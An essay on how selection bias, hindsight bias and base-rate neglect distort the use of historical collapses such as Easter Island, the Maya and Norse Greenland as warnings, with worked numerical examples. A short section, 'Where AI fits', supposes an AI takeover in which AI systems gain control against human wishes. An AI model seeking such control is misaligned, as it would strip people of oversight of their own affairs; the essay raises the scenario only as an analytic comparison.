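# Selection and hindsight bias in the use of historical collapses as warnings

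## What does it mean to cite a past collapse as a warning?

A cautionary precedent is a past case that a writer cites to warn that something similar could happen now. The most familiar is probably Easter Island, in the Pacific. In the magazine article *Easter's End*, Jared Diamond (1995) described how Polynesian settlers cleared the island's forest, lost much of their food supply as a result, and ended in war and cannibalism. He asked whether the rest of humanity was about to follow.

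Citing a past collapse as a warning raises three doubts. The first is why the writer chose Easter Island, for example, when people have cleared forests on many islands. The second is whether anyone living there could have seen the collapse coming, or whether the signs look plain only in hindsight. The third is whether the story is true. Specialists dispute much of the ecocide account, the claim that Easter Islanders destroyed their own society before European contact by destroying their environment. In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter already judged the evidence for it equivocal. How much each doubt matters depends first on what the word "collapse" covers, and then on what the writer wants the case to prove.

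### What counts as a collapse

In his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter defines collapse in political terms: a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The society must have held that level of complexity, or been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, which rules out the Carolingian Empire (to Tainter, just an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building). The loss must take no more than a few decades, and he calls slower or milder losses weakness or decline. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) lists the signs of lost complexity as less social stratification and economic specialisation, a breakdown of central control and the rule of law, smaller flows of goods and information, and less monumental building.

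In his 2005 book *Collapse*, Diamond defines a collapse as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" that is both widespread and long-lasting, and he concedes that the line between a collapse and a milder decline is arbitrary. In *Introducing Collapse*, the archaeologist Guy Middleton (2017) traces the emphasis on population to Diamond's background in ecology and biology, where collapse is something that happens to populations. Middleton reads Diamond as treating the loss of people as the collapse itself, whereas in Tainter's account people may die or move away as a result of a collapse.

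Norse Greenland shows why the difference matters. Norse settlers farmed there in two settlements for several centuries, but by the end of the Middle Ages none remained. Diamond calls this a collapse and pictures it as sudden, with starving people pouring into the rich church farm at Gardar to slaughter the last cattle. Tainter does not count it as a collapse, because the inhabitants died or left and no simpler society replaced the old one. He also doubts that a medieval European society could have lived on Greenland's resources indefinitely, and he raises the same objection to Pitcairn and Henderson, two tiny Pacific islands on Diamond's list. He remarks that if resupply of the International Space Station failed, future historians would draw no broader lesson from the astronauts' fate.

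With the Black Death the verdicts swap. The plague killed perhaps half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Read literally, Diamond's "and/or" makes that a collapse, since a drastic fall in population is enough by itself. By Tainter's test it is nothing of the sort, because the medieval states came through. So the same kingdoms can go on the list of failures under one definition, while under the other each is a surviving society: one that faced comparable pressure, did not collapse, and can therefore serve as a comparison case. They are also a fair example of resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep its main features. (Some authors stretch that word to cover deep change as well.)

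Writers outside archaeology can miss all this. Bettis and colleagues, trying to define "ruin" for the climate, quote both definitions, call them similar, and conclude, as Tainter does, that collapse is fundamentally sociopolitical. A few lines later they cite Diamond in describing Rwanda as a modern collapse. Tainter had objected to that example ten years earlier, arguing that it equates genocide with collapse.

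Authors also disagree about what collapsed. The Western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, but Middleton argues that neither Roman nor Maya civilisation collapsed; particular regimes ended, and the wider cultures survive in changed form. He is equally wary of overly broad definitions. He asks whether giving British women the vote would qualify as collapse under a 2012 proposal that equates collapse with large-scale transformation and sets no time limit. Peace Magazine's review of Luke Kemp's 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* quotes a newer definition that combines losses in hierarchy, population density and energy capture. The common ground is roughly a rapid, large loss of population, political organisation or social complexity, but authors differ on which of these a case must show.

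A political collapse need not be a catastrophe for most of the people living through it. Many archaeologists think that elites usually lost the most, or at least most visibly, and peasant farmers the least. Middleton (2024) reports in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023* that apocalyptic accounts have become less acceptable in the field over the past decade or so. This matters because a collapse can serve as a warning only if it involved a loss that the audience would mind.

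### Four claims that a case might support

Even when the facts of a case are settled and everyone agrees it was a collapse, a writer might use it to support any of four claims: that an outcome is possible, that a certain mechanism can produce it, that a certain sign predicts it, or that it is common. People easily shift from one of these claims to another. Near the end of his article, Diamond argues that if mere thousands of islanders with stone tools could destroy their society, billions of people with machines can hardly fail to do worse. He starts from a premise about what is possible and reaches a conclusion that is close to a forecast.

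One documented case of a society ruining the land it lived on is enough to show that this can happen, even if the writer chose the most dramatic case available. The warning then depends entirely on that one story being true. It also may not apply to societies in different conditions, since what happened to several thousand people on an island without outside contact might not be possible for a trading state with neighbours. Diamond replies that the comparison holds for the whole planet, because humanity can no more escape into space than the islanders could flee into the ocean. The likeness is real, but it concerns only the lack of an exit and leaves open whether the rest of the story would repeat itself.

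A claim about mechanism needs more detail from inside the case, as in Tainter's account of the Abbasid Caliphate, the Islamic empire ruled for long periods from Baghdad. The government set taxes regardless of the harvest and stopped waiving them when crops failed, so peasants had to work the irrigated land harder. The irrigation system had also grown too large and complex for local communities to maintain without the state. Salt built up in the fields, peasants had no reserves, and revolts and civil war followed, after which the state could no longer manage the canals on which its income depended. Between 788 and 915, revenues fell by 55%. The rulers responded to falling yields by demanding more, when they ought to have eased off, and each round of demands made the next shortfall worse. Tainter says nobody can yet explain why they did this.

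A reader can check an account like that link by link, a method political scientists call process tracing. Andrew Bennett (2022) argues in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that this method can support generalisations from a single case, contrary to a common view. In his view, a case study can identify a causal mechanism and the conditions under which it operates, and the finding applies wherever those conditions recur. In the Abbasid case, they would include a tax that ignores the harvest and a canal system that villages cannot run for themselves. If a modern state has neither of these, nor anything that works in the same way, the collapse of Abbasid revenues is weak evidence that it is in danger, however alarming the figures are.

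Predictive signs are harder to test. To test whether deforestation predicts collapse, a researcher needs to find societies that cleared their forests and carried on, since each is a false alarm, and to know how many societies collapsed with their forests still standing. Evidence from Easter Island alone can't supply either. Timing is also a problem. On the dates Diamond used in 1995, which archaeologists have since revised, deforestation was well under way by the year 800 and the population began to crash around 1700, so islanders who took deforestation as a sign of imminent disaster would have been wrong for most of nine centuries.

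To say that collapse is common, a writer needs a base rate, which is how often collapse occurs in the whole group of relevant cases. Choosing that group, called the reference class, is a large part of the difficulty. It could be all inhabited islands, all states that lasted a century, or every society that cut trees faster than they grew back. The rate is likely to vary with this choice, and with whether the writer uses Tainter's definition of collapse or Diamond's.

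Diamond writes that deforestation was "a or the major factor in all the collapses" of past societies that he describes in his book. He had openly set out to describe collapses with an environmental component, and his own fuller title for the book, given in a 2005 review in American Scientist, begins with those words. It is therefore unsurprising that deforestation is common among his cases. They can't be used to estimate how often deforestation leads to collapse, because they leave out collapses elsewhere that had other causes and deforested societies that never collapsed.

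It is possible to know the mechanism in one case without knowing the rate across many, or the reverse. Bennett illustrates this with smoking. Research in the 1960s established that smoking raises the rate of lung cancer across large groups, which was reason enough for governments to discourage it, but doctors could not tell from it whether smoking had caused a particular patient's cancer. A historian of collapse is usually in the opposite position, with a good account of how one society collapsed and very little idea of how often the same conditions lead to collapse.

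### Selection on the outcome and hindsight bias

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way, then using them to explain or predict that ending. Game Theory 101's *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, a teaching page, gives an example. Nearly everyone who has died had been drinking water, so a study of the dead alone would make water look lethal because it would leave out the living, who drink it too. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) writes that this kind of selection gives researchers only half the information they need, because they learn what the chosen cases have in common but not whether the other cases share it.

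Tainter accuses Diamond of something close to this, writing that he seemingly looked for places where bad things had happened and for which he could construct a plausible environmental reason. The charge fits the 1995 article better than the 2005 book, which also covers societies that coped, such as Tokugawa Japan. Tainter's other complaint, that the book treats abandonment, genocide and political breakdown as one kind of outcome, is harder to answer.

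Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely or foreseeable after learning that it happened. Suppose a restaurant opens on a quiet street and closes within a year. Neighbours who would have given it an even chance when it opened now recall that the street was always too quiet and the menu too long. If it had thrived, they would have counted the quiet street as part of its appeal.

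Diamond imagines his readers asking what the Easter Islanders were thinking when they cut down the last palm tree. The question makes sense only to someone who knows that it was the last and what came after. He suggests that forest cover changed too little from year to year for most people to notice. Only the old, he also suggests, could have compared it with the island of their childhood, and palms had long since stopped mattering to the economy by the time the last fruit-bearing one fell. If he is right, the islanders had no obvious warning to ignore. That excuses them, but it also makes the case less useful to anyone hoping to spot the next collapse early.

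Selection and hindsight bias most weaken claims about warning signs, and selection bias also makes claims about how often collapses happen unreliable. A past collapse can still show that such a collapse is possible, provided that the account of it is true.

### Where AI fits

The outcomes that people fear from artificial intelligence may not be collapses at all. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In a gradual loss of control, people lose influence to AI systems in small steps, with no single decisive event. Either could in principle leave the population intact and society more specialised and more centrally run than before, in which case it would meet neither Tainter's definition of collapse nor Diamond's. The ending of the Easter Island story may therefore be irrelevant to an argument about AI. A mechanism from the story is more likely to carry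 over, such as Diamond's suggestion that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on felling trees would have overruled anyone who objected. A writer who uses this mechanism has to show that it operated on the island and that the people building or deploying AI are in a similar position.

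## What goes wrong when only collapsed societies are examined?

Suppose that 100 societies come under serious stress and 20 of them collapse, a base rate of 20%. A researcher who studies only those 20 finds that 18 of them (90%) had cleared their forests. However strong this pattern looks, it doesn't show how often societies that clear their forests collapse, which is what anyone worried about a society doing so now wants to know. Answering that also requires knowing how many of the 80 survivors cleared theirs.

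If 60 of the survivors had also cleared their forests, then 18 of the 78 societies that did so collapsed. That is 23%, barely above the base rate. If only 8 survivors had, the figure is 18 out of 26, or 69%. In general, if s survivors had cleared their forests, the chance of collapse given clearance is 18/(18 + s). A study of only the 20 collapses provides no information about s, so the researcher's 90% is compatible with any chance from 100%, if no survivors had cleared their forests, down to 18%, slightly below the base rate, if all 80 had.

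The likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change an observer's estimate of the risk of collapse. It is the share of collapsed societies that show the sign, divided by the share of survivors that show it. If 60 of the 80 survivors had cleared their forests, the ratio is 90% over 75%, or 1.2. Deforestation is then only slightly more common among collapsed societies, so it is weak evidence that a society will collapse. If only 8 survivors had cleared their forests, the ratio is 90% over 10%, or 9, which makes deforestation a strong warning. Multiplying the odds of collapse by the ratio gives the new odds. The starting odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, become 1.2 to 4 (23%) in the first case and 9 to 4 (69%) in the second.

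| | 60 of 80 survivors had cleared | 8 of 80 survivors had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse rate among societies that cleared | 18/78 = 23% | 18/26 = 69% |
| Collapse rate among societies that did not | 2/22 = 9% | 2/74 = 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of clearance | 1.2 | 9 |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 23% that forests didn't matter in the first of these worlds. Societies that cleared collapsed about two and a half times as often there as societies that did not. Clearing may have been a real danger and still a useless warning sign, because 78 societies in 100 did it. The base rate of 20% is itself mostly an average over societies that had cleared, which is why the 23% looks so close to it. (Nor would the gap between 23% and 9% prove that clearing caused anything, since the societies that cleared might also have been more crowded or had drier land.)

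### How fame changes the sample

Most readers know only the societies that writers cite, not the full list of 100. Suppose writers are ten times as likely to cite a collapse as a survival. The 20 collapses would then get about 200 citations for every 80 that the 80 survivals get, so collapses would make up 71% of the citations. In general, if p is the true rate of collapse and writers are f times as likely to cite a collapse as a survival, the share is fp/(fp + 1 − p). A well-read person who took the cited cases as typical would think that most societies under stress collapse, when four in five survived.

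Choosing cases by outcome alone inflates the apparent base rate of collapse but doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Among the cited cases, 90% of the collapsed societies and 75% of the survivors would still have cleared their forests, so a reader who compared the two groups could recover the ratio of 1.2. That comparison fails if writers pick survivors for their good management, which is a risk for any book that, like Diamond's, pairs collapses with societies that coped. In the world where clearing was common, 20 survivors kept their forests. If a book drew all its success stories from those 20, it would include no society that cleared its forest and survived, so clearing would appear always to lead to collapse. Such a book would be more misleading than one with no survivors, because it would seem to have made the comparison.

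Less careful studies may also be cited more often. In *Climate and society in long-term perspective* (2019), Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues checked 23 quantitative studies from leading journals for seven pitfalls. The studies all linked past climate to wars, plagues or harvests. Sixteen of them took no account of the particular societies that their data came from. Those sixteen had an average citation score of 3.59, where 1 is normal for the field, against 0.83 for the other seven. For every pitfall, the studies that fell into it had a higher average score than those that avoided it, and for five of the seven the difference was statistically significant. The sample is small, and two very heavily cited papers raise the 3.59 average, though it would still be about 2.4 without them. The difference may arise because bold claims attract citations and careful authors make fewer such claims, so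 it doesn't show that carelessness itself attracts citations.

### Geddes's examples and the replies to them

Geddes tested how case selection affected published work in her field, comparative politics. Several scholars had studied the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing workers helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where workers could organise and strike freely, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe. She compared these scores with growth in national income per head between 1960 and 1982.

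Among seven East Asian countries, differences in labour repression statistically accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. The figure was only 7% across the developing world, where more repression went with slightly slower growth, and 1% among countries at least as advanced as South Korea. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Income per head grew by an average of 5.2% a year in East Asia, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so a specialist who studied only East Asia would have selected fast-growing countries without meaning to. An archaeologist who works only in a region known for its ruins could select collapsed societies in the same way.

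Geddes's other main test is closer to the subject of collapse. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military threats help cause revolutions in countries with certain other features, such as self-governing peasant villages. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that she judged to have those features and examined the twenty years after each defeat in war that brought invasion or loss of territory. Seven defeats led to no revolution. One, Bolivia's in 1935, preceded the revolution of 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without first suffering such a defeat.

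Sekhon points out in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that Geddes's data refute Skocpol only if she meant that foreign threats always produce revolutions, or that revolutions never happen without them. If she meant that threats make revolution more likely, the data support her. As a rough count, the nine countries had each been independent for about 160 years, which gives some seventy twenty-year periods in total. One revolution followed the eight defeats, a rate of 12.5%, while two occurred in the sixty or so remaining periods, a rate of about 3%. This support is weak because the whole difference depends on a single revolution. Still, the seven defeats without a revolution seemed to refute Skocpol only because they had not been compared with the periods without a defeat. Sekhon adds that Skocpol never supplied the figures for such a comparison, and that the objection to how she chose her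 cases stands.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, object to both of Geddes's tests. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states with no colonial past and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia, so evidence from Latin America hardly bears on it. On growth, they argue that keeping only the cases with high scores on the outcome usually makes a cause's effect look smaller. In their illustration, the slope of the line relating cause to outcome falls from 0.77 across all cases to 0.18 among the high scorers. This happens because a case with little of the cause can score high only if something else raised its score, and the selected sample contains many such cases. Geddes instead found a stronger link among the fast growers. Collier and Mahoney suspect that she left out some relevant countries and misclassified others, and they call the result ambiguous.

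Examining only collapsed societies can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. A researcher who ranked 20 collapses by severity and found that the worst cases had not cleared more forest than the mild ones might dismiss deforestation as a cause. Deforestation could still explain much of why those societies collapsed and others survived.

Geddes's reasoning about what a one-sided sample leaves out still holds after these replies, because it doesn't depend on her findings about labour or revolution. Her conclusion that such samples carry a high probability of a wrong answer is less well supported. She based it on re-examining three arguments, and she doesn't say how she chose them. They can show that such samples sometimes mislead, but not how often, just as three famous collapses can't show how often societies collapse.

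### Which survivors belong in the comparison

Adding surviving societies to the comparison helps only if they could have collapsed. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to include cases where the outcome did not occur only if it was possible. For example, few people would fault Skocpol for not asking why the United States had no social revolution in 1900.

The invented example shows what happens when a researcher ignores this advice. Suppose the researcher adds 900 small bands of foragers who never cleared a forest and, having no government or cities, had very little that could collapse in Tainter's sense. The base rate drops from 20% to 2%. In the world where clearing was common, 23% of the societies that cleared still collapse, but that now looks like more than eleven times the normal risk, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.2 to almost 15. Clearing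 forests is no more dangerous than before, and the figures rise only because the researcher added societies that kept their forests and were never candidates for collapse.

It is difficult to decide which societies could have collapsed. A writer who believes that clearing forests is fatal can dismiss any society that did so and survived by saying it was never in real danger, and a critic can add societies to the comparison that were never at risk. Calling a society "stressed", as in the example, involves the same decision. The best protection is to define stress before looking at which societies collapsed, using a measure that does not depend on the outcome, such as rainfall or crop yields. Collier and Mahoney add that researchers should not have to compare societies in which different causes were at work, even if a narrower comparison brings back some bias. That is reasonable, but it gives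 defenders of any theory another way to exclude cases that count against it.

A study's end date can also distort its conclusions. Geddes's third example is the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and he suggested that rival groups might learn over time that pushing up prices was futile. Inflation soon rose again. (Collier and Mahoney found that Geddes, when quoting him, had cut a sentence that allowed for the opposite result.) A count of collapses has the same weakness, because some of the 80 survivors may collapse a century after the researcher stops counting. Similarly, a history that ends at a society's lowest point leaves out any recovery.

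### Choosing among historians

The example has assumed that everyone knows which societies had cleared their forests, but researchers must learn this from historians and archaeologists, who disagree. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, argues that social scientists are drawn to historical accounts that already fit the theory they want to test. This causes selection bias even if the researcher includes every relevant society.

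Suppose specialists disagree about 30 of the 60 survivors that had cleared their forests, with some calling the clearing severe and others thinking it was too slight to count. A researcher who believes that deforestation leads to collapse finds the second group more convincing and records only 30 survivors as having cleared their forests. The chance of collapse given clearance then rises from 23% to 38%, and the likelihood ratio doubles to 2.4. Every entry has a respectable source, so a reader who checked the references would find nothing wrong.

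Lustick's remedy is to study and explain the disagreements among historians. Møller (2022), in *The Problem of History*, warns that much of what people believe about the past rests on accounts written long after the events, on outdated research, or on a single biased witness. Møller recommends using recent work, making specific claims and being cautious. In a later essay, Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, Møller observes that researchers often cite Lustick, but mostly just to acknowledge the problem. Møller adds practical rules, such as relying mainly on professional historians and giving page numbers so that others can check, but admits to finding the advice hard to follow, partly because the profession rewards clear findings more than honest doubt.

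For the 100 societies, the simplest safeguard would be to calculate the answer twice, once with each group of specialists. The result should be reported as a range of 23% to 38%, because the evidence doesn't support a single figure.

### What a study of collapses alone can still show

In a well-known 1994 textbook, the methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba write of research designs with only one outcome, "avoid them!" Collier and Mahoney, who quote this advice, think it goes too far and note that the textbook is milder a few pages later. Geddes considers such studies ideal for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, but she denies that they can test the theories they suggest.

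One case in which clearing a forest destroyed a society is still enough to show that it can, however many survivors also cleared theirs. But the researcher's count of 18 does not establish such a case. If three quarters of survivors had cleared their forests, many of the 18 could have cleared theirs and collapsed for an unrelated reason. The researcher has to show that clearing caused the collapse in at least one of them.

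Showing what caused a particular collapse takes evidence from inside the case, as in Tainter's account of the Abbasids. That account does not depend on how many other states taxed their peasants as hard and survived. Jason Seawright notes that, on many current definitions of causation, comparing cases has no inherent logical connection to finding causes. On David Hume's older view, in which a cause is just a regular pattern across cases, a single history could show very little.

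Collier and Mahoney defend these studies but deny that tracing events within a case can cure selection bias. An extreme case remains extreme however closely it is studied. The 20 societies that collapsed may well have had several things go wrong at once, and a historian who studies them closely will find those extra misfortunes and may mistake them for the general rule. Studying only these 20 also can't show what happened when the same mechanism began but something stopped it. Some of the 60 survivors may have come close to ruin and found a way out, which a government in similar trouble would want to know about.

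A study of collapses can also refute the claim that some condition is necessary. Two of the 20 societies still had their forests when they collapsed, so collapse does not require deforestation. Only a collapsed society can be a counterexample to such a claim, so no fact about the survivors could change that conclusion. The procedure goes back to John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which involves comparing cases that share an outcome and eliminating every condition they do not all share.

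Sekhon warns that ruling out causes this way requires perfect data and a cause that always produces its effect. If the researcher has misread the evidence for those two forests, the refutation fails. Even if it succeeds, clearing may still make collapse more likely. In the scenario where only 8 survivors had cleared their forests, clearing greatly raised the risk, even though the same two societies collapsed with their forests intact. No number of collapses can refute the converse claim, that deforestation always ends in collapse, because refuting it takes a society that cleared its forest and survived.

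## Why do some collapses become standard examples?

Writers on collapse draw on far fewer cases than the 100 imaginary societies in the worked example, and the same names recur. In his 2017 book, Middleton tabulates the main cases in eight works published between 1988 and 2012. All eight include the Classic Maya, many of whose cities in Mexico and Central America emptied between about 750 and 1050. Some other famous collapses appear less often than their reputations suggest.

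| Main case | Number of the eight works that use it |
|---|---|
| Classic Maya | 8 |
| Old Kingdom Egypt | 4 |
| Roman Empire | 3 |
| Ancestral Puebloans (Anasazi) | 3 |
| Norse Greenland | 2 |
| Easter Island | 1 |

Of the works counted, only Diamond's *Collapse* uses Easter Island. The counts are rough, since Middleton picked the works as illustrations and two come from the same edited volume. But Easter Island seems to have become famous with general readers without becoming a regular case for scholars who compare collapses, while the Maya are a favourite of both.

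### Explanations that match the worries of the day

Critics of collapse writing often suspect that authors pick cases and causes that reflect the worries of their own time. *The Ancient Maya and the Political Present* (1985), by the anthropologist Richard Wilk, compares published explanations of the Maya collapse with Americans' concerns in the same years. Explanations that involved warfare became more common during the Vietnam War, and ecological ones followed as the environmental movement grew. Wilk concluded that archaeologists were both looking for facts about the past and conducting a half-hidden debate about the politics of the present.

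The timing is suggestive but could have other explanations. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff showed that Maya inscriptions recorded the lives of real rulers, and as scholars learned to read more of them, they found accounts of many battles and captives. They therefore had new evidence of Maya warfare around the time American troops were going to Vietnam. Americans also worry about several things in any decade, so someone looking for a worry to match an explanation will usually find one. Such a comparison is most convincing when the researcher lists the worries in advance and then checks whether the explanations follow them.

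Writers have far more explanations to choose from for the fall of Rome. In *Der Fall Roms* (1984), the German historian Alexander Demandt collected about 210 causes that others had proposed. They include superstition, war on two fronts, lead poisoning, public baths, deforestation, capitalism and even bolshevism, which no one could have proposed before the twentieth century. The list is long partly because people have written about Rome for so many centuries. Many of the causes overlap or could have operated together, so they aren't 210 rival theories. But a writer with almost any worry can find some author who blamed it for Rome's fall, and finding one is therefore very weak evidence that it was a cause.

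Middleton (2012), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, sorts environmental explanations of collapse by whether they attribute it to a change in climate, damage the society did to its own land, or a sudden disaster such as an eruption or an earthquake. He considers environmental explanations the dominant way of thinking about collapse, and links those based on land damage to the environmental movement that grew from the 1960s onwards. An essay on History News Network goes further, saying it is "no coincidence" that such accounts focus on climate change, environmental damage and overpopulation, which are major concerns today.

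Many authors explicitly connect past collapses to present concerns. *Climate and the collapse of Maya civilization*, an article that ties Maya history closely to climate, also asks how modern society will fare in the uncertain climate ahead. The environmental writer Lester Brown, whom Middleton discusses, compares the salt in ancient Sumer's fields and the eroded soil of the Maya with the carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. These examples show that people use old collapses to talk about the present, but not that present worries produced the explanations, because an author can draw a moral from a finding without having distorted the finding to fit it.

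Middleton also attributes the return of climate explanations to much better records of past climates, from lake mud, ice and cave deposits. Climate data and climate anxiety grew over the same decades, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Some climate explanations are also too old to have been influenced by anxiety about global warming. In 1945, and again in the 1970s and 1990s, researchers blamed the environment for the end of Tiwanaku, a state near Lake Titicaca in the Andes.

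Checking an explanation against the evidence is more useful than guessing at its author's motives. Two critics of the theory that drought caused the collapse of Tiwanaku argue that the drought came afterward. A popular theory blamed the eruption of Thera for the end of the Minoan palaces on Crete, until excavators found that the eruption had happened perhaps 30 to 50 years earlier. Several specialists object to the theory that earthquakes brought down the palaces of Mycenaean Greece around 1200 BC, because earlier earthquakes had struck the same region without bringing down the palaces.

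Accounts that stress resilience need the same scrutiny. *Collapse?*, a 2010 news report in Science on a conference in Cambridge, describes scholars who argued that true social collapse is rare. One of them, the historian Poul Holm, complained that researchers had seized on environmental change as "the snappy explanation". The archaeologist Harvey Weiss, who blames drought for the end of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia, in effect accused his opponents of following an older fashion. He retorted that "mushy 1960s multicausality" cannot stand up to modern climate data.

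Middleton favours explanations based on conflict within and between groups. Near the end of his review, he calls the revolutions then under way in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya "a timely reminder" that changing relationships within communities cause change by themselves. If a drought theory deserves suspicion because it appeared in an age of climate anxiety, a conflict theory illustrated with events of its own time deserves some too, although the timing does not make either theory false.

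Governments choose precedents too. Haldon, Mordechai and colleagues write in *Past Answers to Present Concerns* (2024) that policymakers and politicians often look to the past to legitimize their policies, and that the examples they pick are often highly selective and tend to fit their existing assumptions. They add that the lessons people draw from an empire's collapse depend entirely on their own politics, ideology and interests. "Entirely" seems too strong, since a well-documented case can at least rule out some lessons. But Haldon and colleagues want historians to be more involved in policy, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

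### Ruins, data and journals

A case's fame also depends on how visible its remains are, which has little to do with anyone's worries. The Maya built in stone, carved dates into their monuments and then stopped, leaving a conspicuous ending. People who carried on in wooden houses left much less to find. Elizabeth Graham, an archaeologist quoted in the Science report, sees no break in settlement at the sites she has dug along the coast of Belize. She believes that archaeologists have missed other settlements of the period because low mounds are hard to spot in tropical forest. Stephen Houston, who digs inland in northern Guatemala, replies that there "absolutely is a collapse" in his area. Both could be right about their own sites, but most people picture the large inland ruins.

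Survivors can also disappear from the archaeological record by joining another community. Middleton's example is the Greek city of Helike, whose neighbours divided up its territory after an earthquake and tsunami destroyed it in 373 BC. An excavator with no written sources might easily conclude that such a community had died out.

Patchy evidence probably also helps a collapse become a standard example. Martin (2020) suggests in *On Archaeopolitics* that judgements about political organisation may have varied more for the Maya than for any other part of the ancient world, partly because reliable data accumulated slowly and unevenly. A case with spectacular ruins and gaps in the evidence is convenient for theorists, because readers recognise it and few explanations can be ruled out. That may be one reason why the Maya appear in all eight works in Middleton's table, which explain collapse in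 different ways.

According to Middleton, the leading general science journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, prefer novel, interdisciplinary research with definite conclusions. A study linking a new climate record to the fate of an ancient society fits that description better than a cautious paper about pottery and settlement dates. News services then report what these journals print. Middleton recalls hearing on BBC radio that the riddle of the Maya collapse had been solved, and that a moderate drought had been enough to cause it. When he looked up the paper, by two oceanographers, he found a less definite argument and a process that had taken two centuries.

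He bases his account of the journals on experience, not on a count of accepted and rejected papers. It fits Van Bavel and colleagues' finding that other researchers cited the less careful studies of past climate more often. Research funding may have the same effect. A team that drills lake cores can apply to climate programmes as well as archaeological ones, while a team studying royal succession usually can't. This is plausible, but none of these authors has measured it.

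Archaeologists also have their own reasons to offer warnings. A text from the Archaeological Institute of America says that they have often presented their findings as "lessons from the past" to make their work relevant, usually with a moral about overpopulation or environmental damage. The text says that these lessons have had a negligible effect on society, and that portraying the ancestors of Indigenous groups as wasteful and violent has done real harm.

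People also enjoy stories of destruction. In the 1880s a family of fireworks makers toured a show called *The Last Days of Pompeii*, which drew crowds of up to 10,000 to Coney Island in New York. The 1889 version had 400 people on stage, including acrobats and a ballet, and ended with Vesuvius destroying the city. Middleton, who describes the show, compares popular accounts of collapse to Greek tragedy, with a civilisation as the hero ruined by its own mistake. Easter Island, with its giant statues and its last tree, fits that plot much better than a society that ran short of wood, planted more trees and carried on.

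### The cases in Diamond's *Collapse*

Diamond wrote about societies that survived as well as ones that failed, contrary to a common complaint. His past failures are Easter Island, Pitcairn and Henderson Islands, the Anasazi, the Maya and Norse Greenland. He contrasts them with four successes: Iceland, the New Guinea highlands, the small Pacific island of Tikopia, and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867. He also covers modern Montana, Rwanda, Haiti, the Dominican Republic, China and Australia.

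He explains his choices as natural experiments. Nobody can rerun history, so he compares societies that were alike in some ways and different in others, using five factors: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, friendly trade partners, and how the society responded to its problems. He treats Easter Island as the closest case to a purely ecological collapse because it had no neighbours. Pitcairn and Henderson depended on trade with the larger island of Mangareva and could not manage without it. The Anasazi and the Maya both faced drought combined with environmental damage, and the Maya also had wars and written records. Norse Greenland involved all five factors and was the best documented case. He could also compare the Norse with the Inuit, who lived on the same island and remained after the Norse had gone.

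Some of these comparisons are well designed. The Norse and the Inuit faced the same cold with different ways of life. Iceland and Greenland had settlers from the same culture but different fates, and Haiti and the Dominican Republic share one island. Holding the place or the culture roughly constant rules out some rival explanations, which a list of collapsed societies alone cannot do.

The successes get much less space, however. Of the eight chapters on past societies, one covers Tikopia, New Guinea and Japan together, and Iceland shares another with the rest of the Viking expansion. Three of these four successes are included because people looked after their trees. Highland New Guineans planted them, the shoguns restricted logging, and Tikopians kept their island productive while limiting their own numbers, sometimes by harsh means. Without Iceland, the book would include no society that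 cleared its forest and survived.

Iceland's settlers destroyed most of the island's woodland and lost a great deal of soil, yet Icelanders are still there and are now rich. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* covers Iceland as well as Easter Island, so a reader who remembers only Easter Island misses the book's own counterexample to the claim that deforestation always ends in collapse.

Even specialists can overlook the societies that survived. In *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse*, a set of six reviews in an anthropology journal, De Menocal and Cook (2005) warn about megadroughts, which last for decades or centuries. They write that at least three ancient cultures (the Anasazi, the Maya and the Akkadians) went through one and that none survived intact. All three are famous collapses, so they don't show how many societies survived a megadrought. The warning may well be right, but supporting it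 would require a list of megadroughts and what happened to the societies that went through them.

The other reviewers in that set disagree about how well Diamond's method works. Patrick Kirch, an archaeologist whose research on Tikopia and Mangareva Diamond used, rates his work highly and agrees that small islands are good places to study how people and their surroundings affect each other. His main correction concerns seabirds. Easter Island had more than 20 seabird species when the first settlers arrived and only two by historic times. The birds' droppings had fertilised the forest, so killing them off would have made it harder for the trees to recover. This adds a missing piece to Diamond's account of deforestation but doesn't overturn it.

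The anthropologist Alf Hornborg objects to comparing the few dozen people who once lived on Henderson Island with modern China. He lists Diamond's analogies, including those between Maya kings and American chief executives and between Norse Greenlanders and rioters in Los Angeles. He notes that Diamond himself names false analogy as one reason societies fail to foresee trouble. Hornborg and the geographer David Demeritt also doubt that a whole society can "choose" anything, since its members have different interests and some gain from the damage.

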